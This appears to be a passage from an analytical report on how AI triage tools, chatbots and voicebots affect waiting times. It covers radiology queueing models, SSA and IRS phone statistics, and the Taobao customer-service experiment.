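The benefit depends on how busy the radiologist is, because the AI cannot save a patient more time than the patient would have spent waiting. It saves less where radiologists share the work, because waits there are already shorter. With two radiologists, each busy 80 percent of the time, scans would wait only 17.8 minutes without AI.

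AI triage shortens the wait for diseased patients by lengthening it for others. At 80 percent utilisation, 10 of every 100 patients scanned are diseased and wait an average of 35.8 minutes less, while the 90 healthy patients wait an average of 4 minutes more. The time saved and the time lost each total about 358 minutes, so the average wait over all patients is still 40 minutes. A 4-minute delay may not harm a healthy patient, but the AI also misses one diseased patient in 20, and those patients now wait 49 minutes instead of 40.

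Flagging more scans catches more of the diseased ones but also puts more false alarms ahead of them in the queue. If the AI flagged every scan, the reading order would be the same as if it had flagged none. The share of interrupting cases made little difference to the time saved.

Thompson and colleagues also convert the minutes saved into health benefits. They use an estimate that, among patients with a stroke caused by a blocked large artery, 3.9 percent end up less disabled for every 15 minutes sooner they are treated. This assumes that a faster reading speeds up treatment by the same amount, which isn't guaranteed. In the English chest X-ray trial, reports came hours sooner, but diagnoses did not come significantly sooner.

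### Several AIs in one queue

The first model has one AI looking for one disease, so every other patient in the queue counts as healthy. Real queues contain other urgent conditions, and departments have begun to use several AIs at once. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to cover both.

Their main example has three brain conditions: a blocked large artery, subdural bleeding and subarachnoid bleeding. One AI looks for blocked arteries and another for subdural bleeds. None looks for subarachnoid bleeds, although these are also urgent, and the researchers ranked them as more urgent than subdural bleeds for this example. Patients with blocked arteries or subdural bleeds wait much less than before, while patients with subarachnoid bleeds wait longer.

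With the study's inputs, including a reading time of 30 minutes and a single radiologist who is busy 80 percent of the time, scans would wait two hours on average without AI, whatever the patient's condition. With only the blocked-artery AI, a patient with a subarachnoid bleed would wait about 7 minutes longer. With both AIs, that patient would wait about 24 minutes longer, while patients with the two conditions that the AIs look for would save more than an hour and a half. An evaluation limited to those two conditions would show only the savings.

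A department can treat all flagged scans alike or rank them by the urgency of the condition. Ranking saves somewhat more time for blocked arteries and somewhat less for subdural bleeds, but the delay for subarachnoid bleeds is about the same. A less precise subdural AI can help patients with subarachnoid bleeds because it examines the same type of scan. If it raises enough false alarms, it mistakenly moves so many subarachnoid bleeds forward that they are read sooner than they would be without AI.

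The extended model also covers radiologists who finish the scan in hand before turning to a flagged one. In the version with only the blocked-artery AI, this lowers the greatest possible saving by about 25 minutes. The waits then follow a version of the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula with priorities. For class *k*, counting from the most urgent,

*Wₖ* = λ E[*S*²] / 2(1 − *s*ₖ₋₁)(1 − *sₖ*)

where λ and E[*S*²] refer to all cases together and *sₖ* is the share of the server's time that class *k* and all the classes above it take up.

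The formula also applies to support desks, where changing the order of contacts can change even the overall average wait. Before the AI arrived, customers of the agent with a private queue waited an average of 18.7 minutes. That average would have been 13.2 minutes if the agent had always taken routine contacts first, and 27.2 if complex ones had gone first. The agent does the same work in each case, but fewer people wait behind long contacts when short ones go first. As the 2023 FDA paper points out, an algorithm could aim for this by identifying the customers who need the least time. An AI that moved urgent but slow cases forward would raise the average wait, even if it worked as intended.

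### Turnaround times in hospitals

Field results on triage software conflict, perhaps partly because some departments were busier than others. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) studied an AI that moves scans with a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, up the list. According to Radiology Business' *AI triage software significantly reduces radiology report turnaround times, with a caveat*, reports came sooner during regular working hours but not outside them. This fits the model if the queue was longer in working hours, though staffing and routines may also have differed.

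AuntMinnie's *ARRS* describes another study of the same condition, which covered 484 emergency patients. It compared those seen in 2017–2019, before the hospital had an AI, with those seen in 2020–2022, when it did. According to the headline, efficiency did not improve. But the second period includes the worst of the pandemic, when the numbers of scans and staff could have changed. A result like this cannot show whether the AI failed to help or a change in workload hid its effect.

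A hospital study in Singapore found a far larger gain than reordering alone could produce. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival, without AI. After a four-week break, they reported the same X-rays in an order set by an AI, with a tool that drafted the reports. The mean turnaround time fell from 876 minutes to 82.

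If the new order had been the only change, some patients would have waited longer. Instead, the turnaround time fell by about 90 percent in every class:

| Urgency according to the AI | X-rays | Mean turnaround without AI | Mean turnaround with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 28 | 711 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Urgent | 442 | 926 minutes | 79 minutes |
| Non-urgent | 169 | 897 minutes | 83 minutes |
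| Normal | 415 | 826 minutes | 88 minutes |

Sridharan and colleagues attribute the fall in turnaround time in every class to faster reporting. The median time from opening an X-ray to finishing its report dropped from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, and the mean fell by 77 percent. But mean turnaround fell by more than this can explain. If radiologists had worked through a fixed pile without a break, it would have fallen by about the same proportion as mean reporting time, to roughly 200 minutes. Putting critical X-rays first should have raised it slightly, because they took longer to report than normal ones.

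Some of the remaining difference probably comes from how the study measured time. It measured from the start of the radiologist's session, not from when the patient had the X-ray. Radiologists worked from a live list in the first session and a saved set in the second. By the second session they had already seen every X-ray, although the break was meant to let them forget. The researchers mention fewer administrative delays as another possible cause and say their design cannot separate the contributions.

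The effect of the AI's ordering is easier to see in the gap between urgency classes. Median turnaround did not differ significantly by urgency without AI, but with AI it was 19 minutes for critical X-rays and 64 minutes for normal ones. The ordering can explain most of this 45-minute gap, but not the fall of nearly 800 minutes in the overall mean. There were only 28 critical X-rays, however.

### Chatbots as gatekeepers

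A chatbot that answers some customers and refers the rest to staff changes how much work the staff have and what kind of help they have time to give. In operations research, a *gatekeeper* is a first-line worker who either resolves a request or refers it to a more expensive expert. Dada and colleagues treat both chatbots and live agents as gatekeepers.

In their model, a gatekeeper, either a live agent or a chatbot, makes a series of attempts to resolve each request. Each attempt takes a certain time and has a certain chance of success. After a failure, a live agent can try again, hand the customer to an expert with an introduction, or transfer the customer without one. The chatbot makes every attempt it can before transferring the customer without an introduction. The company decides how many agents to employ, how far to train the chatbot and when agents should give up, knowing that these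 decisions affect which channel customers choose.

In one scenario from Dada and colleagues, an agent's first attempt takes 6 time periods and succeeds 70 percent of the time, while the second takes 15 and always succeeds. Without a chatbot, the most profitable arrangement is three agents who transfer every customer after one failed attempt. With a chatbot that resolves 29 percent of its requests, the most profitable arrangement is two agents who never transfer anyone. An agent's mean time per customer therefore rises 75 percent, from 6 periods to 10.5 (6 + 0.3 × 15). None of this rise comes from the case mix, because all requests in the scenario are alike.

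In this modeled scenario, quite different staffing arrangements earn similar amounts. The best earns 2.82 per period, a single agent who transfers every failure earns 2.76, and three agents who never transfer earn 2.70. Across the 12 combinations of wages and training costs that the researchers tried, the best arrangement ranged from seven agents without a chatbot to a chatbot without agents.

Handle time can also depend on the length of the queue. In a version of the model with room for six waiting customers, a simple rule yields close to the maximum profit. If the first attempt fails, the agent transfers the customer when at least three others are waiting and otherwise tries again. Under this rule, a chatbot that shortens the queue will lengthen agents' handle times, even if the requests that reach them are no harder.

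The model is less informative about waiting. In its main version, customers who find their agent busy leave or turn to the chatbot instead of waiting. When there are several agents, the model assigns each customer to one at random, whether or not that agent is free. This keeps the mathematics manageable but rules out pooling, so the staffing figures don't include the efficiency a real team would lose by becoming smaller.

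### Learning when to automate

In *Learning When to Automate*, Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026) consider a company that, unlike the one in Dada and colleagues' model, doesn't know how good its chatbot is and has to find out while the queue is growing. One request arrives in each time slot, and it belongs to one of several types. The company can pay to try the chatbot, which succeeds with an unknown probability that depends on the type. Requests that the chatbot doesn't resolve join a queue for one human agent, whose speed on each type is also unknown.

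The proposed policy switches the chatbot on for a request of type *k* when

*rₖ* × *p̄ₖ* × *Qₖ* ≥ *V*

where *Qₖ* is the number of requests of that type already waiting for the agent, *rₖ* is the cost of leaving one unfinished, and *p̄ₖ* is an estimate of the chatbot's success rate. The threshold *V* sets how much weight the company gives to the chatbot's cost. The estimate is deliberately optimistic for types that the chatbot has seldom tried, so that the company doesn't write it off after a few failures. The agent works on the type for which backlog, cost and estimated speed multiply to the largest number.

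Montanari and colleagues measured the policy by its *regret*, its extra cost over the best policy that knows all the probabilities in advance. They proved that over *T* requests of *K* types, the regret grows no faster than *K*√(*T* log *T*), as long as the chatbot and the agent together have some spare capacity. The extra cost per request therefore shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. In simulations, the policy did better than always or never using the chatbot. However, the agent in those two alternatives ignored queue lengths, so part of the advantage may come from better scheduling rather than better use of the chatbot.

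The simulated service has an offered load of 2.52 without the chatbot, far too much for one agent. If the chatbot tried every request, it would resolve 65 percent of them and reduce the load by 73 percent, to 0.68. The load would fall by a larger share than the requests because the chatbot is best at the types that take the agent longest. The reverse happened at the support desk. The agent's mean handle time would fall from 2.5 slots to 1.9.

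If companies adopt policies of this kind, the chatbot will take more requests when the backlog is long. Staff will then receive a different selection of cases in busy hours than in quiet ones, even if customers send in the same mix all day. Comparing staff handle times between busy and quiet hours would no longer show how they respond to pressure.

### Crediting a change in waiting time

Suppose the original support desk introduces its AI, cuts the team from 15 agents to 11, and finds that the mean wait has risen from 46 seconds to 97. The staffing cut caused that rise, because with 15 agents the AI would have reduced the wait to 4 seconds. But if the company was going to cut the team to 11 anyway, the AI prevented the queue from growing without limit. The AI's measured effect on waiting times therefore depends on what staffing would have been without it.

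The comparison also has to adjust for any difference in the number of contacts between the two periods. At the original desk, with no AI and 15 agents, 10 percent fewer contacts would cut the mean wait from 46 seconds to 17, and 10 percent more would raise it to 129. Ordinary changes in demand could therefore hide the effect of an AI or be mistaken for one. Running both arrangements at the same time keeps demand equal, but if their customers share a queue, the AI also shortens the wait of those it doesn't serve.

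When an AI only changes the order in which cases are handled, the overall average wait is the wrong measure of its benefit. The time saved for urgent cases counts in its favor, and the delays to other cases count against it, including delays to urgent cases that it missed or did not check for. If waits fall for every class of case, as in Singapore, something other than the order must have changed, such as the time each case takes, the number of people working, or the point from which waiting time is measured.

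## How official phone statistics count automated and unanswered calls

An agency can report a shorter phone wait without answering anyone sooner by changing which calls it counts. Automation makes the choice harder, because a call handled by an automated system could be counted as answered, counted as failed or left out. Two US agencies publish enough detail to show how much the choice matters: the Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes.

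### Three waiting times for one month

SSA's main phone statistic is its *average speed of answer*, which was 7 minutes in September 2025. Senator Elizabeth Warren doubted the agency's figures and asked for an audit, which the SSA Office of the Inspector General carried out. *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025), the resulting report, covers the national phone line from October 2024 to September 2025. It reports that in September 2025, callers who stayed on hold until an employee answered waited 19 minutes on average, while callers who accepted a callback waited about 62 minutes for it.

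The 7-minute figure averages both groups, but SSA counts anyone who accepts the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes. The phone system offers a callback when it expects a wait of more than 5 minutes, and most callers accept. Over the year, 23.8 million callers reached an employee through a callback and 9.3 million by holding. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* gives the year's average speed of answer as 15.9 minutes and the average hold as 59 minutes. Callers who held were 28 percent of those who got through, and 28 percent of 59 minutes is 16.5 minutes, so counting callbacks as zero explains nearly all of the gap between the two averages.

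The published figure is therefore roughly the time spent on hold per person who got through. This is useful to know, since someone awaiting a callback can do other things, but it is not the time it takes to reach an employee. If 37 percent of September's successful callers stayed on hold (7 divided by 19), the average time to reach an employee was about 46 minutes, compared with about 95 minutes by the same calculation for October 2024. The published figure greatly understated how long callers waited for help, but it was about right on the improvement, since both it and this estimate roughly halved over the year.

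The average speed of answer can misstate an improvement. If the share of callers who held fell from 37 percent to 20 percent, the average would drop from 7 minutes to 3.8, even if those who held waited exactly as long as before. The same mix effect raises a support desk's handle time, except that here the wait for callers who don't hold is fixed at zero.

### Calls outside the averages

The waiting times also leave out everyone who never reached an employee. The audit's totals for the year's 93.5 million calls show how few of them lie behind each statistic:

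| What happened to the call | Share of calls | Wait counted in the average speed of answer | Caller could take the post-call survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation handled it | 37% | None; left out | No |
| An employee called back | 25% | Usually zero | Yes |
| An employee answered after a hold | 10% | Time on hold | Yes |
| The call was abandoned | 25% | None; left out | No |
| The caller got a busy message | 3% | None; left out | No |

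About 25 million calls ended without service. Some callers hung up, and others missed three callback attempts. SSA also cancels any callback it hasn't made by the end of the day. In September, people who gave up had waited an average of 22 minutes, longer than the 19 minutes successful callers spent on hold.

Turning callers away can lower the average speed of answer, because callers who get a busy message never enter the queue and aren't counted in the average. SSA's average fell from 26.1 minutes in February 2025 to 19.7 in March, when 29.4 percent of callers seeking an employee got a busy message, compared with about 6 percent over the whole year. SSA's capacity may also have improved in March, but the shorter wait doesn't show that it did.

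SSA reports that 87 percent of survey respondents said their issue was resolved on first contact, but only callers who spoke to an employee could respond, so the figure doesn't measure how often automation resolved callers' issues. The agency collects opinions of its automated service through a website form that covers all its channels.

### How many calls automation handled

According to the audit, automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month in fiscal 2025. SSA's new phone platform includes a chatbot that answers 74 common questions. Until April 2025, however, the agency counted automated responses instead of calls, so someone who asked about a replacement card and then about an office's location was counted twice.

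The size of the error can be estimated by comparing monthly counts before and after the correction. The Social Security Administration reported 24.7 million self-service calls from October 2024 to April 2025, or 3.5 million a month. The audit reported 34.7 million for the full year, which leaves 10 million for the five months after the correction, or 2 million a month. In the seven months from October 2025, the count was 1.9 million a month.

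The starting figure is also uncertain. The agency's table gives 6.7 million self-service calls for the first seven months of fiscal 2024. That is nearly a million a month, three times the audit's figure. The auditors did not check the 2024 data. Automation may have grown tenfold or only doubled, depending on which figures are right.

The error also affects the audit's headline finding that SSA served 68 million callers, 65 percent more than the year before. If automation handled 2 million calls a month throughout the year, the total was about 57 million, an increase of 39 percent. The true increase may be between 39 and 65 percent, because demand was unusually high in early 2025, after Congress changed the benefits of more than 3 million people.

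### Accurate and misleading

The auditors concluded that the Social Security Administration's (SSA) published phone metrics were accurate and that its service had improved. The agency presented this as a vindication in *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025). Warren told Nextgov that SSA commissioner Frank Bisignano had "lied about call wait times" and that the true waits were more than three times as long as he had said.

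The auditors and Warren were mostly judging different things. The auditors recalculated the metrics using SSA's definitions and got the same results, apart from problems such as the early automation counts. Warren objected to what the public would take the figures to mean. She has a good case there, because the agency's press release calls the average speed of answer the "average wait time", and someone who stayed on hold in September waited nearly three times that long. SSA had also stopped publishing callback waits in the summer of 2025. Bisignano told lawmakers that the agency changed its metrics to avoid discouraging people from calling.

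The improvement was real, but automation was only one of several possible causes. SSA had moved the national line to the new platform in August 2024. Some queues on it could hold 40,000 calls, while the old system began turning callers away at about 12,000 across all queues. In July 2025, the agency began assigning about 1,000 field office employees a day to the national line. The number of people available to answer rose from 4,052 in June to 5,032 in July, and the average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5. When a queue is close to capacity, 24 percent more staff could easily shorten waits that much without a chatbot.

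There is also little sign that automation left the staff with longer calls. Each available employee served about 560 calls a month from October to April and about 680 from May to September. Employees may have spent more of their day on the phone in the later months, or the earlier surge may have brought more complicated questions. Average handle time would help separate these explanations. SSA published it in April and June 2025 but removed it from its website in July.

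The 2026 figures suggest further improvement, though less than the average speed of answer implies. The percentages in this table come from dividing the number of calls that employees served by the number received:

| October to April | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed of answer, national line | 34.0 min | 20.3 min | 8.4 min |
| Calls that employees served, national line | 34% | 30% | 47% |
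| Calls that employees served, national line and field offices | 38% | 32% | 43% |

In the second year, the average speed of answer improved by 40 percent while a smaller share of callers reached anyone. In the third year, employees on the national line served 5.4 million more calls than in the second, but those in field offices served 3.6 million fewer. Moving staff between the two probably explains part of this. Across both, the share of calls that reached an employee was only 5 percentage points higher than in 2023–24, when the number of calls was about the same. The average wait for field office visitors fell from 23.4 minutes to 20.8 between the second year and the third, so service there did not obviously get worse in other ways.

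Bisignano told Congress that the average wait was under 5 minutes in May 2026, the best in a decade, according to The Daily Upside's *Has Customer Service Actually Improved at the Social Security Administration?* Representative Judy Chu pressed him at the hearing on how the agency counts callers who choose a callback, according to 401(k) Specialist's *Social Security’s Bisignano Reports ‘Record Low’ Wait Times, Yet Lawmakers Say Different*. If those callers still count as waiting zero minutes, the average could be under 5 minutes even if callers who hold wait much longer.

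### The tax agency's Level of Service

For over two decades the IRS has judged its phone service mainly by a percentage called *Level of Service*. Many people take this to be the share of callers who reach an employee. In fact it is

(*A* + *I*) / (*A* + *I* + *H* + *D*)

where *A* is the number of calls that employees answered, *I* the number that ended in a recorded information message, *H* the number of callers who hung up in the queue for an employee, and *D* the number lost to busy signals and disconnections. Calls that stay with a voicebot, an automated system that callers talk to, appear nowhere in the formula. Neither do callers who hang up before they join the queue. The figure that the IRS publicises also covers only its Accounts Management lines, which are about 30 of its 100 or so phone lines.

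Suppose that 100 people call a line whose staff have time for 50 of them, and the other 50 hang up in the queue. The Level of Service is 50 percent. A voicebot then takes 40 of the callers, solves the problems of 7 and loses the other 33. Staff answer 50 of the remaining 60 calls. The Level of Service counts only those 60, so it rises to 83 percent, although only 7 more people got help. If the voicebot took the quickest calls, the remaining ones take longer, so staff look slower and may answer only 45. The Level of Service is then 75 percent, which still greatly overstates the improvement, because only 2 more people got help than before the voicebot.

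The National Taxpayer Advocate's *Objectives Report to Congress* (2026) reviews the filing season up to April 18, 2026. The Advocate heads an independent office within the IRS that helps taxpayers. The Level of Service on the IRS's Accounts Management phone lines was 73 percent. Employees answered 6.9 million calls on those lines, which was 59 percent of the calls received excluding voicebot calls, or 21 percent including them.

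The 21 percent may be too low, because the total seems to add voicebot calls to the calls that the staffed lines received, so a caller whom a voicebot passed to the staff may count twice. Across all IRS lines, employees answered 9.9 million of 48.1 million calls, which is also 21 percent. If every transferred call was counted twice, the share was about 28 percent, still far below 73 percent.

Two of the three busiest lines are not Accounts Management lines, so the headline figure misses them entirely. The figures for each line leave out voicebot calls:

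| Phone line | Calls received | Answered by an employee | Average hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment plans and balances due | 3.4 million | 31% | 45 min |
| Individual income tax | 2.7 million | 67% | 8 min |
| Taxpayer Protection Program | 2.4 million | 19% | 20 min |
| Business and specialty taxes | 2.1 million | 51% | 13 min |
| Identity theft | 1.4 million | 41% | 9 min |
| Appointments at local offices | 1.2 million | 61% | 6 min |
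| Automated collection | 1.2 million | 55% | 19 min |
| Tax professionals | 1.0 million | 72% | 8 min |
| Ordering forms | 677,000 | 51% | 22 min |
| Tax law questions | 598,000 | 78% | 4 min |

The Taxpayer Protection Program line is for people whose refunds the IRS has stopped on suspicion of identity theft. Fewer than one in five of their calls reached an employee. A single percentage for all lines would rise in a year with more tax law questions and fewer stopped refunds, even if no line improved.

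A lower Level of Service isn't always bad, because it can free employees for other work. To reach 87 percent on the Accounts Management lines in the 2025 season, the IRS had to staff the phones for peak demand, and employees spent more than a million hours waiting for calls. The agency lowered its target from 85 percent to 70 percent for 2026, partly so that employees could work through letters and other cases. Idle time fell to about 333,000 hours. The backlog of work needing manual processing still grew from 9 million items to 10.5 million, in a year when the agency had lost more than a quarter of its workforce.

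In January 2026 the IRS replaced Level of Service with the *Assistor Service Rate*, which adds live chats to both the numerator and the denominator. For the 2026 season, the two measures differ by 0.1 percentage points. Bisignano, who is also chief executive of the IRS, announced that it would track average speed of answer, abandonment and time on the line as well. In *Will New IRS Performance Metrics Measure Up?*, Johnson and Holtzblatt ask how these measures will treat callers who hear an automated response before trying to reach a person, which seems the right question given SSA's experience with callbacks.

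### Deflection and resolution

A deflection rate includes unsolved requests, so it doesn't measure *resolution*, or whether the customer's problem was solved. In fiscal 2025, 65 percent of calls to the Social Security Administration (SSA) were not handled by an employee, but that includes the 28 percent that callers abandoned or that met a busy message. The share of callers who use automation is an even weaker measure. SSA's *Social Security Delivers Faster Service to More People* (2025) puts that share at nearly 90 percent, more than twice the share of calls that automation handled.

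IRS voicebots transferred about 46 percent of their calls to staff, so up to 54 percent ended without the caller reaching an employee. But the IRS counts only 17 percent of calls as completed by the voicebot, and callers disconnected in another 14 percent. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *Annual Report to Congress* cites surveys in which about half of taxpayers found the refund-tracking bot helpful and 40 percent found the amended-return bot helpful.

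Callers who reach a person may still not get their problem resolved. Government inspectors monitored 200 calls to the IRS in the 2025 filing season and found critical shortcomings in 52 of them, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *New Report on Poor IRS Service Shows Need for the Taxpayer Assistance*. A fair evaluation of a voicebot should therefore apply the same test of resolution to calls that staff answer.

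One such test is *repeat contact*, the share of people who come back about the same problem within a set time. The Taobao experiment measured this for chats. The measure has to cover every channel, because someone a bot didn't help may write a letter or visit an office instead. Unresolved cases also lead to more calls. When the IRS is slow to process a letter, the taxpayer often phones to ask about it, and someone who calls three times and gets the same unhelpful answer from a voicebot may add three calls to the automated total.

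A service that drives people away for good would score well on repeat contact alone, so *abandonment* should be measured too. It should include people who hang up on the automated system as well as those who leave the queue. From May to September 2025, 3.8 million callers left SSA's automated menu without completing anything, while automation handled about 10 million. Abandonment can also make a service look worse than it is, because some people hang up after hearing what they wanted to know from a recording.

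The most informative measure is the outcome per arriving caller, meaning the share of all people calling about a problem who got it solved, by any route and after any number of calls, and how long that took. This requires linking each person's calls. The IRS does not link even the parts of a single call when it calculates average waits. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS should be more transparent when communicating phone service metrics, report says*, the agency counts each transfer as a separate service, so it records a caller who waits 10 minutes in each of two queues as two 10-minute waits instead of one 20-minute wait.

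An agency can find the outcome of some problems in its own records. By April 18, 2026, the IRS had stopped about 2.6 million returns for identity checks. It released 887,000 refunds after taxpayers proved who they were by phone, online or in person, and 269,000 more using only its own records. It confirmed 59,000 returns as identity theft. About 1.4 million returns had none of these outcomes. Thieves who will never call probably filed some of those, but the rest belong to people still waiting for their refunds, whether or not an employee or a voicebot answered their calls.

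## What field studies of customer service have measured

Official phone statistics rarely record what each caller needed, so they cannot separate the effect of automation from a change in case mix. Studies of individual cases can separate the two better. The most informative so far is the Taobao experiment, in which Alibaba labelled every chat as suitable or unsuitable for its AI, including chats handled by workers who had no AI.

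### How the Taobao experiment kept the comparison fair

Wang and colleagues followed 647 customer service workers during August 2024. For the first 14 days, none of them had the AI. For the next 17 days, the AI started the AI-eligible chats of 302 randomly chosen workers, who supervised it and took over when necessary. These workers handled AI-ineligible chats themselves. The other 345 workers, the control group, handled all their chats themselves.

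Random assignment should give both groups similar incoming chats, and the platform's routing helped because it ignored workers' speed and how many chats they had finished. But random assignment doesn't make the chats handled by people similar. People in the control group handled every chat, while people in the AI group handled the ineligible chats and those the AI failed to finish. If we compared the average length of those two sets, we would mistake a difference in mix for a difference in speed.

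Alibaba's labels solve this problem because they sorted chats by the customer's issue in both the treatment and control groups. In the control group, the label served as a simple *shadow label* (a record of what the AI would have done with a case, kept even when the AI does not act on it). The researchers could therefore fairly compare the ineligible chats in the treatment group with the ineligible chats in the control group, from which the AI had taken nothing.

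According to the paper's appendix, the control group had 15,962 eligible chats during the 17 days with the AI and the AI group had 11,507, or about 46 and 38 per worker. Workers with the AI may have worked fewer hours, or the count may leave out eligible chats that the AI never began. If the labelling worked differently in the two groups, the comparison would be less fair. Wang and colleagues don't discuss the gap. They do show that the mix of issues stayed stable, but they compare the weeks before and after the AI was introduced, not the two groups of workers.

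### Results for each type of chat

The main analysis uses *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in the AI group between the two periods with the change in the control group. This removes lasting differences between workers and anything that affected both groups on the same day.

| Effect of introducing the AI | All chats | AI-eligible | AI-ineligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chats | 100% | 5.8% | 94.2% |
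| Chat duration | −3.2% | −16.8% | −1.8% |
| Customer rating, out of 5 | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.41 | +0.09 |
| Customers who came back within 7 days | +0.3 points (not significant) | +2.3 points (not significant) | +0.2 points (not significant) |

More than half of the overall saving seems to have come from chats that the AI never touched. Weighted by their shares, the eligible chats contribute about 1 percentage point to the fall in average duration and the ineligible ones about 1.7. (These don't add up to exactly 3.2, because the study averages by worker and day.)

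Wang and colleagues attribute the gain on ineligible chats to attention. Taobao workers handle about three chats at once, and workers with the AI switched away from an ineligible chat less often and spent 6 fewer seconds away from it. The average chat lasts 462 seconds, so a 1.8 percent saving is about 8 seconds, and the reduced time away could account for most of it.

Customers with eligible problems gave clearly lower ratings when the AI began their chats, but there were so few of them that a small improvement among other customers outweighed the drop. A company that tracked only its average rating would have missed it.

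The evidence on repeat contacts is inconclusive. About 43 percent of all Taobao chats led to another contact about the same issue within a week. For eligible chats, the 2.3-point increase was not statistically significant, and its margin of error runs from a slight fall to a rise of about 5 points. When the researchers averaged by worker and hour instead of by worker and day, the increase was 2.5 points and statistically significant. Even two or three extra chats per 100 would offset only a small part of the time saved.

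These figures do not measure handle time, and the paper does not estimate how much time workers spent on eligible chats. The labour saving could be larger than 16.8 percent, since a worker may do little work on a chat that the AI finishes, or smaller if supervising the AI takes much attention.

### The chats that the AI finished alone

The 64.6 percent fall in duration given earlier for these chats is an overstatement. Wang and colleagues estimated changes in the logarithm of duration and read them as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes. A fall of 0.646 in the logarithm is a 48 percent fall in duration. The table gives both versions, with each group compared with matched chats that control workers handled.

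| How the AI's chat went | Share | Duration, as published | Duration, converted | Rating | Came back within 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished it | 35.0% | −64.6% | −48% | −0.86 | No significant change |
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | +19.1% | +21% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | +40.8% | +50% | −0.93 | +6.0 points |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +9.5% | +10% | −0.52 | −3.2 points (weak evidence) |

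A vendor who quoted only the top row would be describing about 2 percent of Taobao's chats, because the AI finished 35 percent of the eligible chats, which were 5.8 percent of the total. Nobody could have identified those chats in advance, since they are in the top row because they went well. The chats that the AI made longer are in the other rows.

The chats that the AI finished were also simpler from the start. Payment problems made up 73 percent of them, compared with 41 percent of the chats that escalated for technical reasons. Problems after a sale, such as refunds, made up 3 percent of the chats that the AI finished and 20 percent of the technical escalations. Customers' first messages averaged 8 words in the former and 13 in the latter. The matching adjusts for these differences, but not for unrecorded ones.

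Customer ratings for these chats, however, fell by 0.86 points, twice the average loss for eligible chats. Customers were no more likely to come back for more help, so Wang and colleagues suspect that they disliked how the AI communicated rather than its solutions.

### How much harm did failed attempts do?

The researchers matched chats on what was known at the start, such as the type of problem and the tone of the customer's first message, so the comparison can't separate harm done by the AI from difficulty that was already there. An emotional escalation is by definition a chat in which the customer later became frustrated or doubtful, but the researchers chose its match without regard to whether the customer in the matched chat also became frustrated.

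If, for example, the emotional escalations would have lasted 25 percent longer than their matches even with a person handling them throughout, the AI's attempt would have added 20 percent to their length rather than 50 percent. Alibaba could have found the true figure by running its frustration monitor silently on the control group's chats and comparing the flagged chats with the emotional escalations.

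Case-mix confounding also affects the finding that workers do less damage when they step in early. Chats that workers took over unprompted were only slightly longer than the chats they were matched with, and those customers may have been less likely to come back. Wang and colleagues plausibly conclude that timing matters, but workers chose which chats to take over and may have chosen ones they could still rescue.

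Much of the extra time in emotional escalations probably passed before a worker arrived. After taking over, workers accounted for 43 percent of the exchanges in these chats, compared with 65 percent in technical escalations. They also sent about 9 messages instead of 10. So the worker's handle time may have risen by much less than the chat's duration, if it rose at all. Wang and colleagues think workers were less active because they gave up on customers they thought they couldn't win back.

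Hidden difficulty should matter less when the four groups are combined. It makes escalated chats look worse than they should and chats the AI finished look better, but these errors should roughly cancel because the randomised groups received similar chats overall. For ratings, the four matched results average a loss of 0.45 points, close to the 0.41-point loss in the randomised comparison. For duration, they average a fall of 9.5 percent on the published scale, much smaller than the randomised comparison's 16.8 percent.

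Part of that gap may come from weighting. The main analysis gives each worker's day the same weight, whether it included one eligible chat or ten. Averaging by worker and hour gives a fall of 14.0 percent. The AI almost certainly shortened eligible chats on average, but the size of the estimated reduction depends on the method. Alibaba built this system in May 2024, and a current one would probably escalate far fewer chats.

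### When self-service creates demand

Taobao's customers couldn't choose between workers with the AI and workers without it. That kept demand equal in the two groups, but the experiment therefore can't show whether people ask for help more often once a company automates its service. Older studies of websites suggest that this can happen. Economists use the term *induced demand* for requests that people would not have made without the new service.

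Kumar and Telang (2012), in *Does the Web Reduce Customer Service Cost?*, studied a large US health insurer whose customers could look up their policies, claims and coverage online. Using the website led customers to make 14 percent more phone calls. Calls about information that was clear and easy to find online fell by 29 percent, but calls about ambiguous information rose substantially, perhaps because seeing the details of a claim can answer one question but raise others.

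The number of calls and their mix therefore changed together. Suppose half of the original calls were about clear information. For every 100 calls before, there would now be 114, with 35.5 about clear information. All other calls would have risen by 57 percent, from 50 to 78.5. If calls about clear information take 4 minutes and the others take 12, the average call lengthens from 8 minutes to 9.5, and the total time on calls grows by 36 percent. A manager who counted only the drop in calls about clear information would judge the website a success.

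In *Cost Structure, Customer Profitability, and Retention Implications of Self-Service Distribution Channels*, Campbell and Frei (2009) found a similar pattern at a large US bank. They compared 40,027 customers who began using online banking in 2006 with the same number who had signed up but never used it, matched on their earlier dealings with the bank. The table covers the more active half of the users and shows costs relative to one branch transaction, set at 1.

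| Channel | Cost of one transaction | Change in transactions, relative to non-users | Monthly cost before | Monthly cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch | 1.00 | +9% | 1.75 | 1.90 |
| Call centre | 0.94 | +4% | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Cash machine | 0.31 | −10% | 1.06 | 0.95 |
| Automated phone line | 0.18 | −59% | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Online | 0.09 | About 10 a month, all new | 0 | 0.90 |
| Total | | | 3.62 | 4.27 |

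At one bank, online banking mostly replaced the automated phone line, which was already cheap. It didn't reduce branch visits, and the estimated cost of serving an active user rose by 18 percent. About 90 percent of the online transactions were people looking at their accounts. This took them almost no effort, and many would never have visited a branch to do it.

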